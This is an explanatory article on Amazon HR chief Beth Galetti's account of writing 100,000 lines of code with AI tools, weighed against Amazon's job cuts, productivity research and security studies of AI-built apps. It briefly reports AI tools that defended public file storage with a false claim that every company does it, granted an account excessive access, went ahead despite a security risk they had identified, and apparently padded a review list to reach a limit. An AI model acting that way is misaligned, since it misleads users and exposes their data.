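# Amazon's HR chief, AI coding, 30,000 job cuts and a $2.5 billion training pledge

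## What happened and in what order

Amazon cut about 30,000 office jobs in two rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, signed both memos announcing the cuts. Five days before the first round, she had announced that Amazon would commit $2.5 billion to education and training. On 25 August 2026, she published an article on the company's news site about returning to programming. She wrote that, after 25 years away from it, she had produced more than 100,000 lines of code with AI tools. She ended the article with the training commitment and did not mention the job cuts. Within a week, commentators had brought up the cuts in response.

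### The post of 25 August 2026

By Galetti's account, she began coding with AI a few months earlier, outside work, when she built a calendar app to keep her family coordinated. She was nervous about starting but had something usable within a couple of hours. Her organisation was about to hold a contest called "Everyone Can Build", in which staff would use AI to make an app or tool that solved a real problem in their work or daily life. Her next project, built on a flight back to Seattle, was the app for submitting contest entries.

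Galetti writes that more than 1,500 people were building within a few weeks. By her account, one employee's app replaced a manual process that took nearly four hours with a one-second automated check, and another employee made a desktop pet named Momo that keeps tasks and reminders within a click. She counts the 100,000 lines of code from the contest onward and does not name the software they belong to.

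Three Amazon products appear in the article. Kiro is a development tool that plans, writes and tests software from a description in plain language. Amazon Quick is an assistant for questions about data, research and automated workflows. Aza is an internal assistant that answers employees' questions about benefits, leave, pay and IT. Aza pointed Galetti to the right tools when she did not know how to begin. Amazon sells Kiro and Quick to other companies, so the article is partly an advertisement for them.

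It also makes a brief argument about jobs. Galetti writes that a few years ago, an employee without technical training who wanted a piece of software had to wait for a technical team to build it. Now such employees can build it themselves, which she thinks frees the technical teams for other work. She writes that the tools are "expanding what you're capable of, not replacing it."

PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, soon observed that Galetti, who had signed the layoff memos, was now describing the pleasure of building software again. It also noted that Amazon draws no connection between the cuts and the tools. On 31 August the technology forum Slashdot ran long extracts under the headline *Amazon's HR Lead Uses AI Tool to Write 100,000 Lines of Code* (2026), followed by a note from a long-time reader, theodp, who pointed out that Galetti had used the same Amazon site seven months earlier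 to announce the elimination of 16,000 corporate jobs. The Slashdot story had 142 comments when last counted.

Both outlets worked from Amazon's own text and had no independent evidence about the code or the contest. Their comparison is accurate about the person and the dates, but it does not establish that employees building their own tools had anything to do with the job cuts.

### Amazon's workforce and its head of HR

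Amazon employs "more than 1.5 million" people, according to its *Latest news from Workplace*, and most of them work in warehouses and delivery. It had about 350,000 corporate employees, or office staff, before October 2025, according to PPC Land. Subtracting the 30,000 cuts leaves roughly 320,000, but this is an estimate because Amazon kept hiring in some areas and made smaller cuts in others. That would put the warehouse and delivery workforce at about 1.2 million. This workforce grows each winter, and Chain Store Age reported that Amazon took on 250,000 seasonal workers for the 2025 holidays.

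Amazon's large layoffs affected corporate employees, but the largest announced part of its training pledge, the tuition programme Career Choice, served hourly workers for more than a decade before the company opened it to all salaried US staff in October 2025.

Galetti's organisation, People Experience and Technology (PXT), looks after both groups. It provides HR services and the software behind them. Amazon does not disclose how many people work in PXT.

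Galetti, Amazon's HR chief, started as a software developer in the transport industry, working on package tracking and international systems. Over nearly two decades she rose to chief information officer of transportation businesses, and then ran entire air and ground networks. She does not name her employer, but *Beth Galetti*, a short profile in Fortune, reports that she spent most of a decade at FedEx. In 2013 she was interviewing at Amazon for a transport role when the recruiter asked what she would think of a job in HR. The interviewers had noticed her enthusiasm when she talked about developing people.

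She joined as a vice president of HR that year. The Information's *WTF Summit Recap*, a piece of partner content, puts Amazon's workforce at the time at around 100,000. She is now a senior vice president and reports directly to the chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Fortune.

Counting back 25 years puts her last code at around 2001, about twelve years before she moved into HR. For much of that time she led people who built software, and she writes that she always understood how it was done. This background matters when reading the August post, because a payroll specialist who had never worked near a development team would start out knowing less about software.

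### Timeline

- 17 June 2025. Jassy told employees in a memo on generative AI that he expected the technology to reduce Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. He gave no number.
- 14 October 2025. Del Rey (2025), in *Amazon is planning a new wave of layoffs, sources say*, reported in Fortune that the company was preparing to cut as much as 15% of its HR staff, with further layoffs likely elsewhere.
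- 23 October 2025. Galetti announced Future Ready 2030, the $2.5 billion commitment, on Amazon's news site.
- 28 October 2025. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. In the memo, also on Amazon's site, Galetti called the current generation of AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and told staff to expect further reductions in 2026.
- 28 January 2026. Amazon confirmed 16,000 more. Soper and Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts*, described the combined 30,000 as the largest workforce reduction in the company's history.
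- 4 June 2026. At an event in Dartford, near London, Amazon assigned $1 billion of the training commitment to Career Choice.
- 25 August 2026. Galetti published her post about coding with AI.
- Early October 2026. Amazon confirmed that it was cutting hundreds of jobs in its retail unit. Customer service, seller support and retail engineering were among the teams affected, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*.
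- 27 October 2026. Amazon's engineering leaders revised the guideline that describes the software engineer's role. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, explained that the outcome matters most, and not which tools an engineer uses. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, read the change as putting results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use.
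- Late October 2026. Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services, as recounted in Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026).
- November 2026. Galetti published a one-year update on the training commitment, which Newsroom America's *Amazon Marks One Year of $2.5B Future Ready 2030* (2026) summarised on 12 November.
- 1 December 2026. Amazon cut jobs in books, Kindle, Amazon Business and HR.

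Fortune reported on 14 October, nine days before Galetti announced the training money, that Amazon was planning layoffs and that HR would be among the hardest-hit divisions. If its sources were right, the people running HR are unlikely to have prepared either announcement without knowing about the other. This does not show that Amazon timed one to soften the other, and a training commitment of this size presumably took more than nine days to put together.

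In her January memo on Amazon's site (Amazon, 2026), Galetti acknowledged that some employees might ask whether broad reductions every few months would be the new rhythm. "That's not our plan," she wrote, adding that every team would continue to evaluate its own organisation. Taken literally, the statement has held up so far, since the known cuts of autumn 2026 total a couple of thousand jobs at most, far fewer than in either large round. But those cuts came in three sets between early October and 1 December, and employees who lived through them might not find the distinction very comforting.

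EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) cites two compatible estimates of the December cuts. Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, put them at fewer than 1,000 workers, and GeekWire put them at a few hundred. *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (Betz, 2026) also gives a figure of fewer than 1,000. According to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026), Amazon referred only to a "relatively small number of roles" but confirmed that most were in retail, e-commerce and human resources.

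So some of the jobs cut in December were in PXT, the organisation whose building contest Galetti had celebrated three months earlier. The number is unknown, and without a headcount for PXT, outsiders also cannot tell how close Amazon has come to the 15% reduction that Fortune's sources described.

### Three points that are easy to misread

The $2.5 billion commitment was ten months old when Galetti's post appeared in August 2026, and the $1 billion for Career Choice had been public since June. Galetti listed the $2.5 billion among the key takeaways at the top of her post, next to the 100,000 lines of code. She wrote that the company "is investing" the money, so a reader who hadn't heard of it could reasonably have taken it for news. PPC Land found no new money in the post, only a more precise description of a benefit under which Amazon pays for one AI certification exam a year for each employee.

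Amazon launched the programme five days before the first cuts, as the successor to a training pledge made in 2019, well before the present wave of generative AI. That timing makes it look less like a response to criticism of the layoffs than an August launch would have. HR Dive reported the two October announcements together at the time, so the August commentators were not the first to link them.

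The money is also meant for more than AI training, although the commitment appears at the end of an article about AI tools. In the original announcement, whose wording Galetti repeats in August, Amazon said it would "help prepare at least 50 million people for the future of work". The programmes she listed there include computer science for schoolchildren, preparation for cloud computing jobs, and an apprenticeship in mechatronics, the maintenance of machinery that combines mechanical and electronic parts. When Amazon assigned the $1 billion to Career Choice, it named cybersecurity, software development, logistics, renewable energy and mechatronics as fields of job growth, but not AI.

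The programme is fairly described as general training, though some of it teaches AI. Its Machine Learning University teaches Amazon's own employees to build AI systems. More than 220 of the more than 900 free courses on AWS Skill Builder, the training site of Amazon's cloud business, are about AI and machine learning, according to Newsroom America. Amazon also justifies the whole programme partly by AI, writing on its European site in June of equipping people to thrive "as AI and automation reshape the world of work".

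The 1,500 participants in the "Everyone Can Build" contest came from PXT, Amazon's HR organisation, which includes technical staff as well as HR specialists. Galetti, who leads PXT, wrote that "we opened the competition to every employee on our team" and called it "our internal team competition". She refers to Amazon by name when she means the whole company, as when she writes that every employee "at Amazon" has access to AI tools. The contest's name could suggest that it was open to all 320,000 office workers or 1.5 million employees. The title of a reader's Slashdot submission strengthens that impression by attributing to Galetti the words "Everyone Can Code", which are not in her post.

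## How the HR chief wrote 100,000 lines of code

Galetti (2026), in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, describes only two apps she built herself: the family calendar, which took a couple of hours, and the contest's submission app, which she built in Kiro on a flight. She counts the 100,000 lines in her headline from the contest onward. Taken literally, that count excludes both apps and covers only software she doesn't describe, though she may have meant the count more loosely.

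Galetti does not say how much of the code she kept, whether an engineer reviewed it or whether anyone else uses it. PPC Land noted that she also does not say what period the figure covers, how the lines were counted or whether the total includes code she later discarded. The counting method could change the figure greatly. Software that tracks changes to code usually counts lines added, so having an AI tool rewrite a 1,000-line file ten times can add 10,000 lines to the count while the program stays at 1,000 lines. The count may also include tests and settings files.

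Other people probably used the submission app, since more than 1,500 employees took part in the contest. But Galetti does not mention whether Amazon's engineers checked or reworked it first.

The number itself is plausible. Current tools can produce 100,000 lines quickly, and nothing suggests that she made it up.

### How Kiro turns a request into software

Kiro has a quick mode and a planned mode. In the quick mode, called Vibe, the user asks for something in a chat and the model writes code. The Kiro documentation recommends Vibe for exploratory coding and for prototypes without clear goals. For complex features, it recommends the planned mode, in which the model first uses the prompt to write a specification, or "spec", of what the software should do and how. PPC Land described Kiro as working from a plain-language prompt rather than a specification document, but the planned mode uses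 both.

Galetti does not say which mode she used on the flight or which tool she used to build her calendar app, so the example below is invented. It takes a family calendar through the steps in Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow*.

1. Request. The person asks for a shared calendar for a family of four, in which anyone can add an event and the app warns them about clashes.

2. Requirements. Kiro writes a list of what the app must do, in a fixed pattern of condition and response: when someone adds an event that overlaps another, the system shall display a warning. It also proposes unusual cases and error messages. The person checks the list and adds what is missing. Here, the person has to decide what counts as a clash. Two events for the same child obviously clash, but so do two events for different children if both need a lift and the family has one car. The model does not know about the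 car unless someone mentions it.

3. Design. Kiro proposes the parts of the app, the data it will store, the technology, the handling of errors and a plan for testing. For the calendar this might mean one table of people, one table of events and a web page that everyone opens on their phones. The person approves or changes the design. Anyone can choose between a web page and a phone app, but a person without technical training may struggle to judge whether the design keeps the children's whereabouts private.

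4. Task list. Kiro breaks the design into tasks and works out which depend on others. The event table has to exist before the app can save or display an event. Once it does, the entry form and the weekly view no longer depend on each other. Kiro groups such independent tasks into "waves" and runs each wave's tasks at the same time. The person can change priorities and mark some tasks as optional.

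5. Code. The person starts one task or all of them, and the model writes the code while a display shows which tasks are finished.

6. Tests. Ordinary tests check particular cases, such as whether two dentist appointments at 3 p.m. trigger a warning. Kiro's desktop version also offers property-based testing, in which the computer generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks a general rule. One rule for the calendar is that if event A clashes with event B, then B clashes with A. Such a test can expose faulty code, but it cannot reveal that the family forgot to mention the car.

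Later changes can work the same way. In an example on the Kiro blog, a developer adds two lines to the requirements file, and Kiro creates a new task and changes the code to match. So Galetti, who says she "wrote" 100,000 lines, may have typed only a small fraction of that amount, mostly in English.

It is also unknown how many decisions she made along the way. Kiro's Quick Spec option produces the requirements, design and task list in one pass without stopping for approval. A user who chooses it and then runs every task can get a finished program after reading almost nothing.

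### Why the number of lines reveals little

Galetti gives no dates for the code, so any daily rate depends on an assumption about how long it took. She began "a few months" before the post. If that means three months, and she produced all the code in that time, 100,000 lines comes to about 1,100 a day including weekends, or about 1,540 per working day. Including weekends, the rate would be about 1,700 lines a day over two months and about 550 over six.

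Programmers traditionally produced far less. Some of the best-known figures come from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. Programmers on the system's central control program each completed roughly 600 to 800 instructions a year, and those writing compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, completed 2,000 to 3,000. At 250 working days a year, that is between 2 and 12 instructions a day. On the three-month assumption, Galetti's rate is between 130 and 640 times higher.

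That ratio does not measure productivity, because the two figures count different things. Brooks counted debugged instructions and included time for planning and testing. His programmers were also building an operating system, where a mistake could stop every other program on the machine. Galetti's total may include drafts, and nobody outside Amazon knows what the programs do.

She probably did not read most of the code carefully, given that she runs HR for a company of 1.5 million people. Reading 100,000 lines at ten seconds a line would take about 280 hours, or seven full working weeks. Even at three seconds a line, it would take about 83 hours, or nearly an hour a day for three months.

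Even for finished software, the number of lines depends heavily on style. Here is a clash check for the calendar in two lines:

```
def clash(a, b):
    return a.start < b.end and b.start < a.end
```

And here is the same check in eight:

```
def clash(a, b):
    if a.end <= b.start:
        result = False
    elif b.end <= a.start:
        result = False
    else:
        result = True
    return result
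```

Both versions give the same answer for every pair of events. The difference in length grows when a programmer copies code instead of reusing it. Suppose the calendar has ten types of event, such as school, sport and medical, and the entry form takes 50 lines. A programmer can write the form once and let the user pick the type, which takes 50 lines, or copy the form for each type, which takes 500. Measured by line count, a programmer who copies the form is ten times as productive. The family sees no difference between the two programs until the form has a bug, which someone has to fix in ten places if the form was copied.

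AI tools make this problem worse, because extra lines now take almost no effort to produce. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI can raise the number of lines without raising productivity if the code is wordier but does the same thing. The established open-source projects in the study averaged 1.1 million lines and 710 contributors. Galetti's total would be about an eleventh of such a project, far more than a calendar or an entry form should need. She may have built many small programs or one large one, or the total may include a lot of repetition and rewriting.

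In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) interviewed Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro. One of the article's main points is that people game lines of code. It recommends that teams instead track how often they have to undo a change or repeat a request to the AI, and judge success by results for customers. As Bishop read it, Amazon's revised guideline for its software engineers gives similar advice. Counting the text that AI models process, a newer habit, has similar weaknesses, as the title of *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) suggests.

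No single replacement for lines of code as a measure of productivity is generally accepted. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, and a typical study used only five of them.

Comparing the time Galetti spent with the years a human would have needed to write 100,000 lines is also a poor way to measure time saved. Epoch AI, a research group, treats such estimates as an upper bound, because without AI people would build less or build something different. Galetti is an extreme case because without AI she would presumably have written no code at all, as in the previous 25 years.

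### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Researchers can measure speed more directly by letting programmers use AI on some tasks and not on others. The best-known trial of this kind found that AI slowed programmers down. Becker and colleagues ran it between February and June 2025 for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task, then compared how long the tasks took. Because the developers defined the tasks before this random assignment, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

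Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. For example, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 without it, but a developer who believed in a 20% saving would have guessed that it would take about 149 without AI. Among outside experts, economists expected a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers expected 38%.

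This result is out of date and was always narrow. The developers knew their large projects extremely well, and most of them used AI models that are now several generations old. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have saved more time. Galetti's apps were such projects, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to her speed. The gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed is more relevant, because her account rests on her own impression.

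METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers and 4% less among the new ones. The uncertainty ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

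The researchers consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most. Some participants also did other things while AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, worked in the background, so it was hard to record the time for any one task.

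Agents have become more common since then. Kam told Doerrfeld that one engineer on the Kiro team might have as many as 50 running at once. "Agents can produce code," she said, and the engineer's job has moved towards planning the work, dividing it up and checking the results. A trial that times one person on one task is not well suited to measuring this way of working. AI very likely speeds up most programmers in late 2026, but trials have not established by how much.

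Surveys give larger numbers, which should be read with caution. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some low-value work so quick that people start doing it. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but does not matter much to the project. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

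Trials inside companies found benefits even with older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, with 4,867 developers in all. Developers with access to an assistant that suggested code as they typed completed 26% more tasks, though the true effect could plausibly lie between about 6% and 46%. Completed tasks are also a looser measure than METR's, since developers can divide the same work into more tasks.

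One of the newest trials, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), is closer to Galetti's situation because its participants were not professional programmers. The company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, its coding agent. None had adopted a coding agent before. After six months they had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. Papers take a long time, so some of the benefit may come later. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which makes its finding of no increase in papers more credible.

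Studies of software companies and app stores show a similar loss between code and finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in coding led to smaller gains in released software. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise. The researchers attribute the loss to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 0.25, adding AI without adding human effort soon stops helping much.

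Review is one of those human steps. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. Galetti's account doesn't cover review. If nobody reviewed her code, she avoided the delay but may have missed problems a reviewer would have caught.

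### What her background changes

After 25 years, Galetti, a former developer, had probably lost her fluency in current programming languages and tools, which is the skill AI supplies best. She would have kept a general understanding of how software stores data, why it fails and what a test is for. Her years as a manager also gave her practice in describing what she wanted and judging the results, which Kam now considers much of an engineer's work. Her experience is therefore decent evidence that AI can bring a former developer or a technical manager back to building software, though it is a single success story published by the company that sells the tool.

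It is much weaker evidence about people who have never programmed. They can clearly get something working. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a woman built an app for managing school trips, entirely in Romanian, during an online AI course. The tool made significant mistakes, which she had to find through testing and get corrected. The paper presents her success as proof that non-programmers can get the apps they need without expert help, but one case cannot show how many others would give up.

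Beginners are probably at the greatest disadvantage when it comes to finding mistakes. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 people who build software by describing it to AI, found that non-coders, novices and professional developers had broadly similar views of the quality of their code. That is not very reassuring, because people who cannot read code have fewer ways of noticing that it is bad. The survey concludes that AI has spread access to building software more evenly than the expertise to evaluate it.

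Some errors are also hard to notice by running the program. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared AI agents with chatbots on statistical programming. Agents removed almost all the failures in which a program crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran normally and gave a wrong answer. In the family calendar, anyone would notice a crash, but a reminder that arrives an hour late after the clocks change could go unnoticed until someone misses an appointment.

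Practice with AI does not necessarily close the gap. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, according to PPC Land. Participants who asked the AI for explanations, instead of having it do the work, did not show the same drop. All the participants were already developers, so the trial does not show how much a complete beginner would learn.

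Researchers disagree about whether experience increases or reduces the benefit of AI. In the three company experiments, less experienced developers gained more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites more recent work in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers. The change in tools might explain the difference, since suggestions for the next line help someone who is stuck, while directing an agent well requires telling good work from bad. Bennett (2026) registered an experiment, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, that measures participants' coding knowledge and career experience beforehand to test whether the benefit of AI grows with each. If it does, a colleague who has never programmed can expect worse results than Galetti's from the same tools.

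## The contest for employees without technical training

Galetti told everyone in PXT that they needed no technical background to enter "Everyone Can Build". Some entrants probably had one, since PXT also employs engineers. She does not say how many did, and she describes two apps without giving their builders' jobs.

Her figure of more than 1,500 counts everyone who had started building. She does not report how many finished, how Amazon judged the entries, who won or whether anyone still uses the results. The figure is good evidence that employees were interested in the contest but weak evidence that they built working software.

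The two apps have little in common. Momo, the desktop pet, serves one person, who misses a reminder if it breaks. Galetti credits the other app, the one-second check that replaced nearly four hours of manual work, with "saving tens of thousands of hours annually," but she does not say what it checks.

### What the saved hours amount to

The lowest round number that fits "tens of thousands" is 20,000 hours a year. At four hours each time, employees must have been doing the task about 5,000 times a year. A full-time post is roughly 2,000 hours a year, so the saving equals about ten posts. Higher readings of the phrase give proportionally higher results:

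| Hours saved a year | Times the task came up | Per working day | Equivalent full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 12,500 | 50 | 25 |
| 90,000 | 22,500 | 90 | 45 |

None of these is implausible at a company with 1.5 million employees, where 5,000 checks a year is one for every 300 people. But the annual figure must be a projection, since the contest was at most a few months old when Galetti wrote. The four hours may include time spent waiting for someone else to reply. Even if the check takes one second, someone still has to deal with whatever it flags. If that averages half an hour per check, it uses 2,500 of the 20,000 hours, and the saving falls to just under nine posts.

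Whether Amazon then needs fewer people depends on how the task was divided among employees. If 1,000 employees each did it five times a year, each would save 20 hours a year, or about 24 minutes a week, and would probably use the time for other work or a slightly less hurried day. If ten people did nothing else, the app would replace their whole job, and Amazon would have to find them other work or let them go. If a team of 50 spent a fifth of their time on it, the team could manage with 40 people, and Amazon might get there by leaving vacancies unfilled. Galetti does not say how many people shared the task.

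Employees may also spend some of the saved time correcting AI output. People Matters, an HR news site, cites a Guardian report in which several current and former Amazon office workers described reviewing, rewriting or discarding flawed AI output. The accounts are few and concern AI tools in general, so they are weak evidence about this app.

Even if all ten jobs disappeared, they would equal one for every 3,000 corporate jobs Amazon had cut. Both large rounds of cuts almost certainly came before the contest.

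### Whether engineers gain time

Galetti argues that employees no longer have to wait for a technical team. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon HR chief wrote 100,000 lines of code after cutting 30,000 jobs*, describes this as a claim that the queue for engineers shortens as people build more for themselves, so engineers can take on harder work.

This is partly convincing. Engineers have to rank requests, and a small tool for a dozen HR specialists may never reach the top. The person with the problem also tends to understand it better than an engineer who reads about it in a request.

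But these tools save engineers time only if engineers would otherwise have had to build them. Momo helps its owner, but it saves engineers no time if none of them would ever have built it. The apps that do save them time are likely to be larger ones that many people use and that handle company data, so they are also the most likely to need an engineer later. When another system changes its format, for example, someone has to repair the app that reads from it. If that job falls to engineers, they lose some of the time they gained to support requests. Amazon has published no figures on the time saved or the time spent on support.

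Rijo reports that when Amazon launched the desktop version of Quick in April 2026, it said employees had already built apps and deployed them to thousands of colleagues without a development process. Amazon presented this as an advantage, and it was one for the builders, but an app with thousands of users still needs upkeep.

Amazon has run into a related problem among its engineers. According to the e-commerce news site Shopifreaks (2026), an internal document about Amazon's retail business, obtained by Business Insider, stated that AI "dramatically lowers the barrier to building new tools". Teams were creating overlapping tools faster and had less reason to retire the old ones. AI systems were also making copies of internal data that could outlast the original. One system, Spec Studio, kept showing private details of code after Amazon had withdrawn access to them. Amazon proposed using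 AI to find the duplicates and nudge teams to merge them. In the October memo to engineers, Terkowitz and other engineering leaders also warned that making lines of code a target could increase complexity.

Who answers for AI-written code became a public question in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week. One locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. Fortune (2026), relying on the Financial Times, reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, and that someone then deleted the reference. Six days later, Fortune reported Amazon's reply that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The company blamed its own systems for what they had allowed an engineering team to do. If Amazon is right, the lesson for the contest is that the controls around an app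 matter at least as much as who or what wrote it.

### How secure AI-built apps are

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) is the most thorough audit of live apps. "Vibe coding" means building software mainly by describing it to an AI. The researchers collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, then randomly selected 200 of the web apps that were live. AI tools audited each app four times and produced 11,150 raw reports. After removing duplicates and reports that did not hold up, two of the researchers checked the rest by hand and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit.

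Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical. The most common type, in 64% of apps, was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they have no right to. More than half of the vulnerabilities arose because the AI left out a precaution that the app needed but nobody had requested. The family calendar in the previous section had the same problem when nobody told the model that the family had only one car.

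The 91% figure doesn't measure how much a lack of training matters. Deng and colleagues did not establish who had built the apps, and some of the builders were presumably professionals. They also did not audit a matching set of apps written by people. Professionals make security mistakes too. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), none of 44 professional developers produced a fully secure solution, with or without AI. Non-programmers' main disadvantage is probably that they are less able to find and fix a flaw afterwards, a difference that *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha et al., 2026) also emphasises.

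A study closer to office work has a weaker method. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked three chatbots for scripts to collect product data from websites, send templated emails and sort files. They then had Claude Code review the nine scripts, and it reported exploitable flaws in every one. However, they had told it to list at most five problems per script, and it listed exactly five for each, 45 in total. It may well have added problems to reach the limit, and the final list includes minor items such as unused code. The result is a reason to have someone check such scripts, but it is not a reliable measure of how often they contain exploitable flaws.

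The wording of a request can greatly affect how often an AI agent introduces a security flaw. Deng and colleagues took 70 of their vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent repeat the task three times under each of eight set-ups. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production cut this to 11.0%, and giving the agent a set of security instructions cut it to 11.9%. Asking the agent to review its own changes barely helped, nor did switching to a stronger model. A request with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had identified the risk but gone ahead anyway.

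A larger experiment found that security instructions have a drawback as well as a benefit. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote descriptions of 100 web apps and had two AI tools build each one with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced the problems that automatic scanners reported by about a third, and serious problems in the apps' own code fell by nearly half. But the apps built with it also declared roughly twice as many dependencies, the outside packages of code that a program relies on. Each dependency can develop security problems of its own, so these apps started out safer but needed more maintenance. Because the scanners also report false alarms, the difference between the two versions is more reliable than the totals.

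Apps that employees build can also leak data without a sophisticated attack. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli security company, found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other files made with four popular building services. About 5,000, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. One hospital app exposed patient complaints and staff schedules. On some services, apps were public unless the user changed a setting. Red Access sells protection against such leaks, and two of the services complained that it had not given them the addresses they needed to investigate, but Axios confirmed several of the exposed apps itself.

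Much less is known about upkeep. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 AI-written changes in 6,299 established software projects. The changes had introduced 484,366 problems, and 22.7% of the problems tracked were still there in the latest version. Most were "code smells", which make a program harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. These projects had maintainers, many of them presumably experienced, but an app that an HR specialist built in a few weeks may have nobody to maintain it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, found that nobody has measured what such software costs to maintain over three to five years.

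### What companies require

The closest published parallel to Amazon's contest comes from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype for assembling marketing videos that a non-technical colleague had built with AI. When their team prepared it for wider use, the AI recommended making the file storage public and defended this by claiming every company does it. It also gave an automated account the power to create access passes far beyond what the task required. The team caught both mistakes before they did any harm.

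Koul and colleagues then wrote security rules that load into every AI session and added automatic checks to block unsafe code even when the AI doesn't follow the rules. The platform went out to 150 users during a hackathon. This story supports both sides of the argument about engineers' time, because the colleague built something useful without waiting for engineers, but engineers were needed to make it safe.

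Many companies have no such rules. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and an IBM study in which only 37% of organisations had policies to manage AI or detect unauthorised use. Amazon's contest was at least official, and entrants who used Kiro or Quick used tools the company controls. Galetti does not describe the security rules for entries. A company of Amazon's size surely has some, but it is unknown whether anyone applied them to 1,500 people's projects.

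ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, sorts AI-built software into three levels of risk. Prototypes and internal tools need only a light review if they contain no real customer data. Internal administration tools and connections between data systems need a separate testing environment and a person to review the code. The highest level covers regulated work and financial systems.

Under this scheme, an HR app such as the one-second check could count as an internal tool, an administration tool or, if its results feed into payroll, part of a financial system. The review it needs depends more on the data it handles and the consequences of an error than on the fact that only employees use it.

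### Safeguards for an HR app

For example, an HR specialist might build an app that compares leave requests with each employee's remaining leave.

The app handles personal data, possibly including medical reasons for absence. The quickest way to build it is to export a spreadsheet from the official system, but that creates a second copy with its own, probably looser, access rules. The builder can avoid this by developing the app with invented records and then having the finished version read only the fields it needs from the official system. It can check leave using dates and balances without reading diagnoses.

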